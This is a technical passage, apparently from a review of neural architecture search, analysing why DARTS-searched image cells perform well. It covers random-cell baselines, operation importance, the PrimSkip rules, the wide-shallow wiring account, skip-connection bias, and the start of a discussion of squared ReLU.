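The DARTS search space is too large for such a table, but a sample can show how much its cells differ in accuracy. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, fully trained 214 random DARTS cells on CIFAR-10. The cells' accuracy ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%, with a mean of 97.03% and a standard deviation of 0.23 points.

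Some of this spread is noise. When Yang and colleagues trained 32 cells twice with different seeds, a cell's accuracy changed by 0.13 points on average. If the noise is roughly normal, a single run has a standard deviation of about 0.12 points, and noise accounts for about a quarter of the variance among the 214 cells. That leaves real differences with a standard deviation of about 0.2 points, so the null hypothesis is false for the DARTS space, but only just. One training run per cell is not enough to rank cells reliably, since Kendall's tau between the two sets of runs was 0.48.

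Training made a much larger difference. Yang and colleagues trained eight random cells under ten protocols, ranging from plain training to a combination of several tricks, such as altering the training images and training for 1,500 passes instead of 600. The gap between the plainest and most elaborate protocols was over 3 percentage points, though part of it is due to network size, because the most elaborate protocol also used more channels. The largest gain of any search method over random sampling on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 points. Under the most elaborate protocol, the best random cell reached 98.15%, 0.25 points below the best published result at the time.

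That last figure comes from an experiment with eight search methods on five image datasets. For each combination, Yang and colleagues compared eight searched cells with eight random ones from the same space, trained the same way. In 13 of the 40 combinations, the searched cells were worse on average. Only one method, PDARTS, did better than random sampling on all five datasets. Some differences were larger than on CIFAR-10, in both directions. On CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes, relative changes ranged from −3.4% to +2.9%.

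Yang and colleagues also built a deliberately poor search space. They replaced the separable and dilated convolutions with plain ones in sizes from 1×1 to 11×11, and average pooling with a second size of max pooling. The 56 cells they trained from this space were only 0.18 points worse on average than ordinary DARTS cells. They concluded that the fixed, hand-designed layout around the operations contributes more than the choice of operations.

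These results depend on the search space. *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (Bender, Liu and colleagues, 2020) used ImageNet, a much larger dataset, and search spaces that let each layer have its own settings. In the largest space, which has about $10^{43}$ designs and also lets the search choose the width of each layer, the search method reached 76.6% accuracy. A single random design averaged 71.7%, and the best of 250 reached 74.9%. All of these networks ran at about the same speed, so the search didn't gain accuracy by choosing slower ones. In the smallest space the gap was narrower, with the search method at 76.3%, a single random design at 74.1% and the best of 250 at 75.6%.

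Bender and colleagues also used weight sharing, but tuned it more carefully, which shows that it doesn't always ruin a search. In their experiments, the earlier published design MobileNetV3 reached 76.5%, so even here the search mostly matched what already existed. Random controls are still in use. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) includes a control that starts from 16 random designs, whereas its main search starts mostly from a known design and small mutations of it.

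### The importance of single operations

If DARTS cells differ by about 0.2 points beyond the noise, something about them must account for it. Wan and colleagues looked for it across the whole search space instead of studying one top design. They started from NAS-Bench-301, a collection of trained designs with a surrogate, a model that predicts a design's accuracy without training it. To build it, Zela, Siems and colleagues (2020, *Surrogate NAS Benchmarks*) trained about 60,000 DARTS designs on CIFAR-10, collected through random sampling and a range of search methods, and fitted several kinds of predictor to the results. To save compute, they used networks with 8 cells instead of the usual 20 and trained them for 100 passes through the data instead of 600. Wan and colleagues took the training part of this collection, more than 50,000 designs, and concentrated on the best 5%.

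For each operation in each of these designs, they calculated a quantity called Operation Importance:

$$\text{OI}(\alpha,\, e := o) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}|} \sum_{\alpha' \in \mathcal{N}} y(\alpha') \;-\; y(\alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the cell, $e$ is one of its connections, $o$ is the operation on that connection, and $y$ is the accuracy of the resulting network. The set $\mathcal{N}$ contains the neighbors of $\alpha$, which are the cells that differ from it only at this connection. They have either a different operation there or the same operation with one end attached elsewhere. Operation Importance is the average change in accuracy from changing that connection. An operation that helps gets a negative value, because changing it lowers accuracy, and one that hurts gets a positive value. Wan and colleagues call an operation important if the absolute value exceeds 0.001, or 0.1 percentage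 points, which is about the size of the noise between training runs of good designs.

This is a removal test that uses every possible replacement. It avoids having to choose one substitute, but it needs many more measurements. Each connection has six alternative operations and up to three alternative sources, giving about 120 neighbors for a full design with two cells. Testing the neighbors of the top 5% of designs would take more than 300,000 training runs, so Wan and colleagues used the surrogate's predictions instead.

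They chose XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, as the surrogate. On unseen designs, it explained 83% of the variance in accuracy, and Kendall's tau between predicted and true rankings was 0.82, ignoring differences below 0.1 points. Wan and colleagues give the standard deviation of accuracy in the collection as 0.8 points. The unexplained part therefore has a standard deviation of about $0.8 \times \sqrt{0.17} \approx 0.33$ points, roughly three times the threshold for importance.

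This is less damaging than it looks, because part of the unexplained variance is training noise, which no predictor could remove, and errors for near-identical cells probably cancel to some extent. A surrogate can even be more accurate than a single training run, because it pools information from similar designs. Zela and colleagues showed this on NAS-Bench-101, where each design has three runs. They fitted a surrogate to one run per design, and it predicted the average of the other two with a mean error of about 0.34 points, compared with 0.45 when the first run itself was used as the prediction. Still, if an individual operation's estimated importance is near the threshold, the estimate shouldn't be trusted without training some networks.

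The predicted ranking of operations carried over to real networks when Wan and colleagues trained some. They picked 30 of the top designs at random and switched off half of each design's 16 operations, one after another, retraining from scratch each time. When they started with the least important operations, they had to switch off six on average before accuracy fell significantly. When they started with the most important ones, accuracy fell quickly, and some networks stopped learning altogether. Switching off the two most important operations lowered accuracy about as much as switching off almost half of the operations, starting with the least important.

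Eight of the 16 operations belong to the reduction cell, which halves the image resolution, and these matter little. In another experiment with 30 designs, Wan and colleagues replaced the reduction cell with a copy of the normal cell and found no significant change in accuracy. Replacing the normal cell with a copy of the reduction cell did lower accuracy. The reduction cell probably matters less because an 8-cell network contains only two of them. Using the normal cell's design for both removes the need for a separate search and shrinks the space from about $10^{18}$ designs to about $10^9$. Many of the six dispensable operations were probably in the reduction cell.

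Good normal cells consisted overwhelmingly of three of the seven operation types: the two separable convolutions and the skip connection. The two dilated convolutions and the two kinds of pooling appeared occasionally but were almost never important. In the worst 5% of designs, pooling was common and harmful. Wan and colleagues suspect that pooling inside the cells is redundant because the fixed layout already reduces the resolution between them.

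Wan and colleagues compared two groups of 1,000 designs, only one of which allowed pooling. The predicted trade-offs between accuracy and resource use were about the same in both groups because, although pooling has no weights, skip connections need just as few resources.

### The pattern in the best cells

A good cell needs separable convolutions, but their exact position matters little. Skip connections are much more sensitive to position, and a badly placed one can lower accuracy. Wan and colleagues identified good positions using frequent subgraph mining, which finds small wiring patterns that recur in many graphs.

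Wan and colleagues first deleted the unimportant operations from each of the top designs and kept the rest as a graph. They then used an algorithm called gSpan to list every pattern that occurs in at least 5% of these graphs. Simple patterns are common whether or not they matter; a single separable convolution, for example, will appear in almost every graph. So they also drew random parts of the same designs, with the same number of connections as the important parts, and counted the patterns in those. They ranked the patterns by how much more often they occur among the important parts than among the random ones.

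Nearly all of the top patterns combine separable convolutions with a skip connection from one of the cell's inputs. Such a skip works as a residual link, and 98.5% of the top designs contain one, compared with about half of random designs. (The figure for random designs is consistent with a rough calculation. On average, about five of a random cell's eight connections come directly from an input, and each has a 1 in 7 chance of being a skip, so the chance of at least one is $1 - (6/7)^{5.1} \approx 0.55$.) Skip connections elsewhere in the cell made little difference.

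The 98.5% is only a correlation, and the designs are not independent. Many of them came from search methods that derive new candidates from earlier good ones, so a feature of one successful design can spread to hundreds of later ones. Wan and colleagues partly addressed this by examining cells from six recently published methods, five of which had contributed nothing to the collection. The important parts of all six showed the same pattern.

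Engineers already knew this pattern well. Residual links had been standard in image networks for years, and Xception, a hand-designed network, combines them with separable convolutions. Wan and colleagues conclude that the search methods may not have found much beyond known designs. That is a fair description of the cells, but we can infer little from it about what automated search could find in a less restricted space, such as Primer's.

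### Random cells that follow the pattern

A pattern that good cells share may still not be what makes them good. Wan and colleagues tested whether it is sufficient by generating random cells under two constraints:

- **Skip:** the first intermediate node receives a skip connection from each of the two inputs.
- **Prim:** every other operation is a separable convolution, 3×3 or 5×5.

The first node then just adds the two inputs, and because all four nodes feed the output, this sum goes directly to the cell's output. Cells that satisfy both constraints and are otherwise random are called PrimSkip.

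Wan and colleagues generated 100 such designs and trained 30 of them to check the surrogate's predictions. In the small networks of NAS-Bench-301, the average predicted error was 5.24%, and fewer than 1% of the designs in the training collection did better. Only about 5% of the collection did better than the worst of the 100, which had a predicted error of 5.46%. Either constraint alone also narrowed the range of errors, but combining them worked best. The 30 trained designs gave similar results.

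They then built full-size networks from two PrimSkip designs and retrained nine published cells with the same protocol. They also edited the nine cells to fit the pattern by replacing operations of the wrong type, adding missing residual links, turning other skips into convolutions, and using the normal cell as the reduction cell. They left the wiring unchanged. The errors are for CIFAR-10.

| Cell | Original error | Edited error | Edits to the normal cell |
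| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DARTS | 2.44% | 2.36% | 1 |
| BANANAS | 2.39% | 2.42% | 1 |
| DrNAS | 2.27% | 2.31% | 1 |
| GAEA | 2.31% | 2.18% | 0 |
| NAS-BOWL | 2.33% | 2.23% | 2 |
| NoisyDARTS | 2.57% | 2.42% | 4 |
| DARTS_PT | 2.33% | 2.35% | 2 |
| SDARTS_PT | 2.46% | 2.36% | 4 |
| SGAS_PT | 2.92% | 2.48% | 3 |
| PrimSkip 1 | 2.27% | – | – |
| PrimSkip 2 | 2.29% | – | – |

(These errors are lower than those in earlier papers because the training included an extra technique that blends pairs of images.)

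The two random designs did as well as the best published cell. Editing improved six of the nine published cells, but that count proves little by itself, since nine coin tosses give six or more heads a quarter of the time. Wan and colleagues put the noise at 0.05 to 0.1 points, so only SGAS_PT's improvement of 0.44 points clearly exceeds it. The edits did no visible harm, which is the more useful result. The parts that didn't fit the pattern could be replaced, even though each cell had been published as the product of a sophisticated method.

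On ImageNet, the two PrimSkip designs had errors of 24.4% and 23.9%. The published designs ranged from 24.0% to 27.3%, and some of their searches had used ImageNet directly. This comparison is less controlled because Wan and colleagues took the competitors' figures from the original papers. Noise on ImageNet is about 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points. Size may also play a role, since the PrimSkip networks were the largest in the table, with 5.7 million weights compared with 4.3 to 5.6 million for the others. The pattern favors larger networks because it fills the cell with convolutions and leaves out pooling.

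The two constraints, which Wan and colleagues describe as moderate, exclude almost every cell. Fixing the first node leaves 180 ways to wire the other three, and their six operations have two options each. This makes $180 \times 2^6 = 11{,}520$ cells out of about a billion, or roughly one in 90,000. The reduction is successful because two short rules pick out a tiny region in which nearly every cell is good. The rules leave the depth and width of the cell open, and the sampled designs varied in both, which is relevant to a competing account that attributes the success of searched cells to wide, shallow wiring.

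The result is weaker as evidence against search in general, because people could write down the two rules only after analyzing tens of thousands of trained networks, many of them produced by search methods. Wan and colleagues argue that a much smaller sample would be enough. They fitted another surrogate to 200 designs and recovered most of their findings. But the accuracies for these designs came from the NAS-Bench-301 surrogate, not from training, so they had none of the noise of real runs. The experiment shows that 200 data points are enough to imitate the larger surrogate, but not whether 200 real training runs would be enough.

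### Other search spaces and simpler statistics

Wan and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on NAS-Bench-201, which rules out surrogate error because all 15,625 of its designs have been trained and measured on three image datasets. Its cell has six connections and only one possible place for a residual link. The Skip constraint alone made no significant difference here, unlike in the DARTS space, but both constraints together again gave designs close to the best possible.

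The paper notes that a random sample of 50 PrimSkip designs contained the best design for each dataset. This is less surprising given that only $2^5 = 32$ designs in this space satisfy both constraints. It is striking, though, that the best of all 15,625 designs was among those 32 on all three datasets, and was a different one each time.

Lopes, Degardin and Alexandre (2023), in *Are Neural Architecture Search Benchmarks Well Designed?*, analyzed three exhaustively trained collections (NAS-Bench-101, NAS-Bench-201 and TransNAS-Bench-101, which covers seven vision tasks). For each type of operation, they averaged the accuracy of all designs that contain it at least once. Convolutions had the highest average except in autoencoding, where a network has to reproduce its input and skip connections did best. They also found that a subset of the operations is enough to get close to the best possible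 accuracy. Their statistic is much cruder than Operation Importance because it ignores where an operation is and what surrounds it, but it needs no surrogate and leads to a similar conclusion.

The exception for autoencoding suggests that the useful features depend on the task. Kadlecová, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) studied this more systematically in *Surprisingly Strong Performance Prediction with Neural Graph Features*. They described each design by simple properties of its graph: how often each operation occurs, the shortest and longest paths from input to output through given types of operation, and the number of connections at each node. A predictor trained on these features and the results of up to 1,024 designs usually did better than one based on zero-cost proxies, which are scores computed from an untrained network.

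Much of the apparent predictive power of those proxies comes from counting convolutions, and most of them are poor at telling similar designs apart. The one that best predicted accuracy on NAS-Bench-201, called nwot, clusters designs by their number of convolutions. Another, jacov, had a correlation of 0.8 with accuracy among designs with one convolution and of 0 among those with five.

Kadlecová and colleagues then asked which features their predictor relied on most. For autoencoding, it was the shortest path made up only of skip connections, which agrees with what Lopes and colleagues found. For scene classification, the number of connections at each node was important. The important features also differed between search spaces on the same task. On CIFAR-10, the number of connections mattered in NAS-Bench-101 and the DARTS space, but short paths through skips and convolutions mattered more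 in NAS-Bench-201. Two rules that describe good DARTS cells may therefore not apply in other search spaces.

Good predictions from simple features also don't guarantee a short explanation. For the DARTS space, Kadlecová and colleagues removed every feature they could calculate exactly from the others, and 546 remained. The predictor did worse with these than with the full set.

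## Experiments on training speed in wide, shallow cells

The two PrimSkip rules specify which operations a cell uses but not how they are connected. An earlier paper, *Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-Based Neural Architecture Search* (Shu, Wang and Cai, 2019), did nearly the opposite, describing cells mainly by their wiring. It found that well-known searched cells tend to be wide and shallow, and that such cells train quickly. Because searches score candidates after shortened training, that speed may be why they selected these cells.

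### Measuring width and depth

The depth of a cell is the number of connections on the longest path from an input to the output. The width measures how much of the cell reads directly from its inputs. Each intermediate node has width $c$, its number of channels, and counts only in proportion to the share of its incoming connections that start at one of the cell's inputs. If every node has two incoming connections and $k$ of all these connections start at an input,

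$$\text{width} = \frac{k}{2}\,c$$

Seven of the eight connections in the published DARTS cell start at an input, giving a width of 3.5c. The eighth links two intermediate nodes, so the longest path runs from an input through both nodes to the output, giving a depth of 3. The AmoebaNet cell, found by evolutionary search, has five intermediate nodes and ten connections. Eight connections start at an input, giving a width of 4c, and the other two lie on the same path, giving a depth of 4.

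| Cell | Search method | Intermediate nodes | Width | Depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DARTS | gradient descent | 4 | 3.5c | 3 |
| SNAS | gradient descent | 4 | 4c | 2 |
| AmoebaNet | evolution | 5 | 4c | 4 |
| ENAS | reinforcement learning | 5 | 5c | 2 |
| NASNet | reinforcement learning | 5 | 5c | 2 |

The largest possible width is 4c with four nodes and 5c with five, and the smallest possible depth is 2. Random wirings rarely come close to these limits. In the DARTS space, only 13 of the 180 possible wirings are at least 3.5c wide, and the average width is about 2.6c. With five nodes, at most about one random wiring in 500 reaches 5c.

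The evidence that these cells are also unusually shallow is weaker. Shu and colleagues made 13 randomly rewired versions of AmoebaNet, and five of them were shallower than the original. The depth measure is also crude, because a skip connection counts as much as a convolution even though it passes its input through unchanged.

### Rewiring cells and swapping their operations

To find out what makes these cells train fast, Shu and colleagues randomized one aspect of a cell at a time. In the first control, they kept the operation on every connection but randomly picked a new source for each connection from the earlier nodes. In the second, they kept the wiring and randomly picked a new operation for each connection. They trained networks of 20 cells for 600 passes over the data, without the usual regularization, which would have affected convergence.

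The original DARTS cell trained faster and more steadily than its rewired variants on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the variants trained more slowly the narrower and deeper they were. AmoebaNet, ENAS and NASNet showed the same trend. Swapping the operations left the training curves close to those of the original cells, although the smallest networks had about 30% fewer weights than the largest.

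The default learning rate of 0.025 might have happened to suit the original DARTS cell, so the researchers also trained that cell and two rewired variants at a tenth and at ten times that rate. The cells ranked in the same order at both rates, though the differences were small at 0.0025. At 0.25 the differences were larger than at the default rate, and the narrowest and deepest cell failed to converge on either dataset. Much of the advantage of wide cells therefore seems to be that they tolerate large training steps.

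These results are curves, not single numbers for each cell, so a figure like Primer's recovered fraction can't be calculated from them. Rewiring also changes width and depth together. Some ENAS variants had the same width of 3.5c but depths from 3 to 5, which could have helped separate their effects, but the analysis groups variants only by width.

### Smoother loss surfaces and less noisy gradients

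Shu and colleagues explain the faster training by the smoothness and gradient variance of the loss, viewed as a surface over all possible settings of the weights. The loss has smoothness constant $L$ if moving between any two settings changes the gradient by at most $L$ times the distance between them, so a small $L$ means a smooth surface. The gradient variance $\sigma^2$ measures how much the gradient differs between random samples of training data.

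Both appear in a 2013 theorem by Saeed Ghadimi and Guanghui Lan. For $N$ training steps at a constant learning rate $\gamma$ below $1/L$, it gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f(w_R)\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2\,(f(w_0) - f^*)}{N\gamma} + L\sigma^2\gamma$$

The left side is the expected squared length of the gradient at a randomly chosen step, which is small once training has converged. On the right, $f(w_0)$ is the initial loss and $f^*$ is the lowest possible loss. More training shrinks the first term but not the second, which grows with $L$ and $\sigma^2$. A large $L$ also rules out large learning rates, which fits the failure at 0.25.

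The researchers then moved the weights of trained networks in two random directions and plotted the loss and the gradient variance at each point. The original DARTS cell had a broad, nearly bowl-shaped region around its final weights. In narrower, deeper variants, this region was smaller and steeper, and the gradient variance was higher. These plots support the explanation only indirectly, because they show a two-dimensional slice of a space with millions of dimensions. They also show the region around the end point of training, whereas a search selects an architecture much earlier.

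The paper also offers two theorems about a simplified cell. It has one input $x$ and $n$ intermediate nodes, and every operation is linear, meaning that it multiplies its input by a weight matrix with no activation function. In the widest cell each node reads the input directly, and in the narrowest each node reads the node before it:

$$y_i = W_i\,x \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat{y}_i = W_i W_{i-1}\cdots W_1\,x$$

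The output joins all the nodes together, and any loss function may follow, including further cells. Let $\lambda_j$ be the most that $W_j$ can stretch a vector, which the paper calls the largest eigenvalue. Let $L_i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ be bounds on the smoothness constant and gradient variance for $W_i$ in the widest cell, with the other matrices held fixed in the case of $L_i$. For the narrowest cell, Theorem 4.2 then gives a smoothness bound of

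$$\hat{L}_i = \Big(\prod_{j=1}^{i-1}\lambda_j\Big) L_i$$

and Theorem 4.3 a variance bound of

$$\hat{\sigma}_i^2 = n\sum_{k=i}^{n}\Big(\frac{\sigma_k}{\lambda_i}\prod_{j=1}^{k}\lambda_j\Big)^2$$

Suppose there are four nodes, every $\lambda_j$ is 1.5 and all the $\sigma_k$ are equal. For the fourth weight matrix, the smoothness bound grows by a factor of $1.5^3 \approx 3.4$ and the variance bound by a factor of $4 \times (1.5^3)^2 \approx 46$.

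These are upper bounds, so the gradient of a real narrow cell isn't necessarily 46 times as noisy. Part of the factor comes from slack in the proof. The leading $n$ comes from an inequality for a sum of $n$ terms, but the sum for the last matrix has only one term. Without the unnecessary 4, the factor would be 11.4. The direction of the effect also depends on the matrices. If every $\lambda_j$ were 0.8, the smoothness bound of the narrowest cell would be about half that of the widest.

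The proof of the smoothness theorem also assumes that the same gradient arrives at each node in both cells, which is generally false because the nodes hold different values. For example, suppose the nodes are single numbers, $w_1 = w_2 = w_3 = 1.5$, and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}y_4^2$. The second derivative with respect to $w_4$ is then $x^2$ in the widest cell and $(1.5^3 x)^2 \approx 11.4\,x^2$ in the narrowest, which exceeds the factor of 3.4 that the theorem allows. The example still supports the general idea that stacking operations makes the loss surface less smooth. But the evidence that wide cells train faster comes from the training experiments, and the theorems add little to it.

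### Final accuracy of the widest cells

To test whether wide, shallow wiring makes cells accurate as well as quick to train, Shu and colleagues rewired all five published cells to have the largest width and smallest depth in their search spaces. They retrained the original and adapted versions with the usual regularization on the two CIFAR datasets and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes. The table gives test errors, with the original cell first and the adapted cell second.

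| Cell | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NASNet | 2.65% → 2.80% | 17.06% → 16.86% | 31.88% → 32.05% |
| AmoebaNet | 2.76% → 2.91% | 17.55% → 17.28% | 32.22% → 33.16% |
| ENAS | 2.64% → 2.76% | 16.67% → 16.04% | 30.68% → 31.36% |
| DARTS | 2.67% → 2.73% | 16.41% → 16.15% | 30.58% → 31.33% |
| SNAS | 2.88% → 2.69% | 17.78% → 17.20% | 32.40% → 32.61% |

The adapted cells had lower error on CIFAR-100 in all five cases, but higher error on Tiny-ImageNet in all five and on CIFAR-10 in four. On average, the error fell by 0.39 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and rose by 0.55 on Tiny-ImageNet. The average rise on CIFAR-10 was 0.06 points, which is too small to distinguish from noise.

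The comparison only partly isolates the effect of cell width and depth. The normal cells of SNAS, ENAS and NASNet already had the maximum width and minimum depth, and the adaptation also rewired the reduction cells. Only the normal cells of DARTS and AmoebaNet became wider. Their errors on Tiny-ImageNet rose by 0.75 and 0.94 points, the two largest increases in the table, but the ENAS error also rose by 0.68 points with no change in the width of its normal cell.

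The randomly rewired cells gave similar results. For every architecture except AmoebaNet, some of them were more accurate on CIFAR-10 than the published cell. The best ENAS variant was only 2c wide and had a depth of 6, the maximum for five nodes. Some of these wins are probably luck. Yang and colleagues' measurements imply a standard deviation of about 0.12 points for a single run, so the luckiest of 13 equally good cells would score about 0.2 points above their average.

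A search on small images might overrate shallow cells. *BaLeNAS* (2021), which presents another DARTS variant, describes shallow cells as easy to train and usually excellent on small datasets but less competitive on large ones. The Tiny-ImageNet results fit this description, although CIFAR-100 favored the widest cells and has no more images than CIFAR-10.

Wide, shallow wiring plausibly explains why the searches chose these cells, but not why they are accurate. In the terms used for Primer, it is a poor reduction of the accuracy gain, because making cells as wide and shallow as possible doesn't reliably improve accuracy, and random departures from the pattern often do no harm.

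### Do searches choose these cells because they train fast?

Shu and colleagues compared finished cells but didn't rerun any search under different conditions. They showed that published cells train fast and that searches use short training, and inferred that the short training led searches to pick fast-training cells. This is plausible, but a more direct test would change the search's selection criterion and check whether the search still picks wide, shallow cells.

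Fil, Ru and colleagues (2021), in *DARTS without a Validation Set*, did something close to this. Their version of DARTS, called TSE-DARTS, adjusts the blending weights to lower the sum of the training losses over 100 consecutive steps instead of the loss on held-out data:

$$\text{TSE} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} L_t$$

TSE-DARTS favors networks that learn quickly, as measured by a low sum of training losses, yet it chose much deeper cells than ordinary DARTS. If searches chose shallow cells because they train faster, TSE-DARTS should have chosen even shallower ones. In the DARTS space, where depth can range from 2 to 5, ordinary DARTS chose normal cells of depth 2. The deeper TSE-DARTS cells consisted largely of separable convolutions and often had no skip connections. The best had an error of 2.73% on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.00% for the version of DARTS with the same compute and memory requirements.

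This is a serious objection to the speed account, but it has a weak point. The full effect of an architecture on the sum has two parts. The architecture changes the loss directly at the current weights, and it changes how the weights move in later steps. Calculating the second part is expensive, so Fil and colleagues left it out:

$$\nabla_\alpha \text{TSE} \approx \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\partial L_t}{\partial \alpha}$$

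Here $\alpha$ stands for the blending weights. The omitted part captures how an architecture makes the network's weights learn faster, so in practice the search rewarded low loss during training more than fast learning. It also measured this loss in a network that blends all operations, which may behave differently from a single cell trained alone.

Fil and colleagues suggest other explanations. The searches may select for smooth loss surfaces rather than speed. Alternatively, the depth may come from the last step of the search, which keeps the connections with the largest blending weights and can produce a wiring that the optimization never really favored. They also found that cell depth depends on the size of the network used in the search. With 20 cells instead of 8, TSE-DARTS picked shallower cells and a moderate number of skip connections, so the total depth of the network stayed roughly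 constant. A search can therefore favor shallow cells partly because of the depth of the whole network.

Shallow cells are sometimes the right choice. In NAS-Bench-1Shot1, a set of search spaces without skip connections, DARTS and TSE-DARTS both chose mostly 3×3 convolutions. In one of these spaces, DARTS picked the shallowest cells possible and reached 93.35% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the deep cells of TSE-DARTS reached 87.87%.

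Two other search methods show that the preference for wide, shallow cells is common but not inevitable. *Neural Architecture Search on ImageNet in Four GPU Hours* (2021) scores cells without training them, using one measure of how easily a network should train and another of how complex a function it can represent. Across 20,000 random cells from the DARTS space, wide, shallow cells tended to score better on both measures, so the preference remains even without training. *Stabilizing Differentiable Architecture Search via Perturbation-based Regularization* (2020) adds a new regularization method to DARTS. Its best cell, with a width of 3c and a depth of 4, is narrower and deeper than the published DARTS cell.

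### The preference for skip connections

DARTS also tends to fill cells with skip connections, which is a related and more damaging problem. *Progressive Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019), which introduced the PDARTS method, already attributed this to training speed, since skip connections often let gradient descent lower the loss fastest.

Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Theory-Inspired Path-Regularized Differential Network Architecture Search*, turned this into a theorem. They hold the blending weights fixed and train the network's ordinary weights by gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$. For very wide layers and a squared-error loss, each step multiplies the training loss by at most $1 - \eta\lambda/4$, where

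$$\lambda \;\propto\; \sum_{s} a_s^2 \prod_{t<s} b_{t,s}^2$$

In this formula, $a_s$ is the blending weight of the convolution between node $s$ and the last node, and $b_{t,s}$ is the weight of the skip connection from node $t$ to node $s$. A larger $\lambda$ guarantees faster training. In a term with two skip connections, doubling both of their weights multiplies the term by 16, while doubling the convolution's weight multiplies it by only 4. Since the weights of the operations on a connection sum to 1, a search that follows the fastest fall in the loss will tend to raise the skip weights and lower the convolution weights.

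The researchers tested this on 8-cell networks trained on CIFAR-10. They started with only 3×3 convolutions and replaced 0%, 37.5% or 62.5% of them with skip connections. Networks with more skip connections converged faster. A second theorem gives a cell with two short branches a better guaranteed rate than a cell with one long branch, which agrees with the account of shallow cells. Like the bounds for the linear cell, though, these theoretical results compare guaranteed rates, not actual speeds.

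The finding is compatible with the control in which swapping operations hardly affected convergence, because random swapping rarely produces a cell with many skips. If all seven types of operation are equally likely, only about 9% of variants have three or more skips among their eight connections, and Shu and colleagues trained ten random variants of the DARTS cell. Their control shows that a typical change of operations has little effect on convergence, but it does not establish what happens when one type predominates.

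Correcting for speed seems to help. Zhou and colleagues built a search that penalizes skip connections more than other operations and rewards long paths through operations with weights. The resulting cell had an error of 2.32% on CIFAR-10 and 24.1% on ImageNet, compared with 2.76% and 26.7% for the published DARTS cell. The search differed from DARTS in other ways, so this doesn't prove that speed caused the problem.

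Something other than training speed may also explain DARTS's choices. *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (Zela, Elsken and colleagues, 2019) tested DARTS in several reduced search spaces. In one, each connection could only be a 3×3 separable convolution or a skip, and DARTS chose skips almost everywhere. In another, each connection could be the same convolution or an operation that replaces its input with random noise, and DARTS chose noise for five of the eight connections in the normal cell. Noise doesn't help a network learn, so training speed is an unlikely reason for that choice.

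Zela and colleagues instead blame sharp curvature, where the validation loss changes steeply as the blending weights change. Turning the final blend into a cell does little harm if the loss around it is flat, but the cell can be much worse than the blend if the loss is sharply curved. Across 24 architectures in one of the spaces, curvature correlated with test error at 0.867. Stopping the search at a rapid rise in curvature reduced the average CIFAR-10 error from 4.42% to 3.41% in the space with skips, and from 6.95% to 4.17% in the space with noise.

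The two explanations are compatible. Fast training could shift the blend towards skip connections, while curvature determines how much accuracy is lost when the blend becomes a cell. Under either explanation, a search can keep improving its own score while the cells it would return get worse.

### How the two accounts of searched cells fit together

Shu and colleagues measured how fast cells train and found that wiring matters but operations hardly do. Wan and colleagues measured final accuracy and found that good cells need residual links and separable convolutions, while depth, width and most of the wiring can vary freely. Their findings about the same designs differ mainly because they measured different things.

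Real differences in accuracy among random DARTS cells are small, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 points on CIFAR-10. Two training curves 0.2 points apart look almost the same on a plot that runs from low accuracy to above 90%. The operations could therefore account for most of the differences in final accuracy and still seem unimportant in the convergence experiment.

The PrimSkip rules allow all 180 wirings, with widths from 1.5c to 4c and depths from 2 to 5, so they don't favor wide cells. The sampled cells varied in both width and depth but were consistently accurate. This is the strongest evidence that wide, shallow wiring isn't what makes a cell good, although noise could hide a small effect of width.

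The two accounts overlap on skip connections. A residual link improves accuracy, and skips also speed up training, so a search that rewards training speed will find a useful feature. But it can add too many skips, because they can keep speeding up training after they stop improving accuracy. Wan and colleagues found that skips were mostly harmful in the worst 5% of cells, possibly because there were too many of them or too few separable convolutions alongside them.

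A search choosing a feature is thus not good evidence that the feature improves the final network. The same caution applies to Primer's search, which trained its candidates for at most seven hours, but its two main changes have since passed tests with much longer training. For image cells, a safeguard that takes little compute is to train several finalists separately before choosing one. Dhanush M and Joseph (2026) did this in *Low-Rank Weight Sharing for Neural Architecture Search*. They trained the five cells that scored highest in their image-classification search for 50 passes over the data each, and the cells' ranking changed.

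## Replications and production use of squared ReLU

Squared ReLU is the easier of Primer's two changes to test elsewhere, because it adds one operation to the feed-forward sub-layer and no new weights. Later experiments support the claim that it beats plain ReLU, but mostly don't support the stronger claim by So and colleagues that it also beats gated units such as SwiGLU. Most large language models now use gated units, so switching them to squared ReLU may gain nothing.

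### Possible explanations

The first explanation is that squared ReLU is a form of gating without the extra weight matrix. It equals a ReGLU layer whose two input weight matrices are identical, because each unit then gates itself and outputs $u \cdot \max(u, 0) = \max(u, 0)^2$. This equality holds only when the layers have the same number of hidden units, but a gated layer has three weight matrices instead of two, so researchers usually make it a third narrower to match the weight counts. With vectors of length $d$, a standard layer with $4d$ hidden units has $2 \cdot d \cdot 4d = 8d^2$ weights, and a gated layer with $\tfrac{8}{3}d$ hidden units has $3 \cdot d \cdot \tfrac{8}{3}d = 8d^2$. With equal weight counts, squared ReLU therefore has 50% more hidden units, but each is less flexible. We can't determine from the algebra which layer is better, so the idea that squared ReLU captures the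 benefit of gating is an interpretation.

It would also be an incomplete explanation, since it's unclear why gating helps. Noam Shazeer, who tested gated units in Transformers in 2020 and later co-wrote the Primer paper, attributed their success to "divine benevolence". Queiruga (2026), in *Divine Benevolence is an x^2*, offers an explanation from approximation theory. A ReLU layer computes a function made of straight pieces, while a ReGLU layer computes one made of parabolas. Suppose the layer has a single input between 0 and 1, and its $n$ hidden units divide this range into pieces of width $h = 1/n$. A straight piece can match the target's value and slope but not its curvature, so the error shrinks like $h^2$. A parabola can also match the curvature, which leaves an error of order $h^3$. The number of weights $P$ is proportional to $n$, so

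$$\text{error}_{\text{ReLU}} \propto P^{-2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{error}_{\text{ReGLU}} \propto P^{-3}$$

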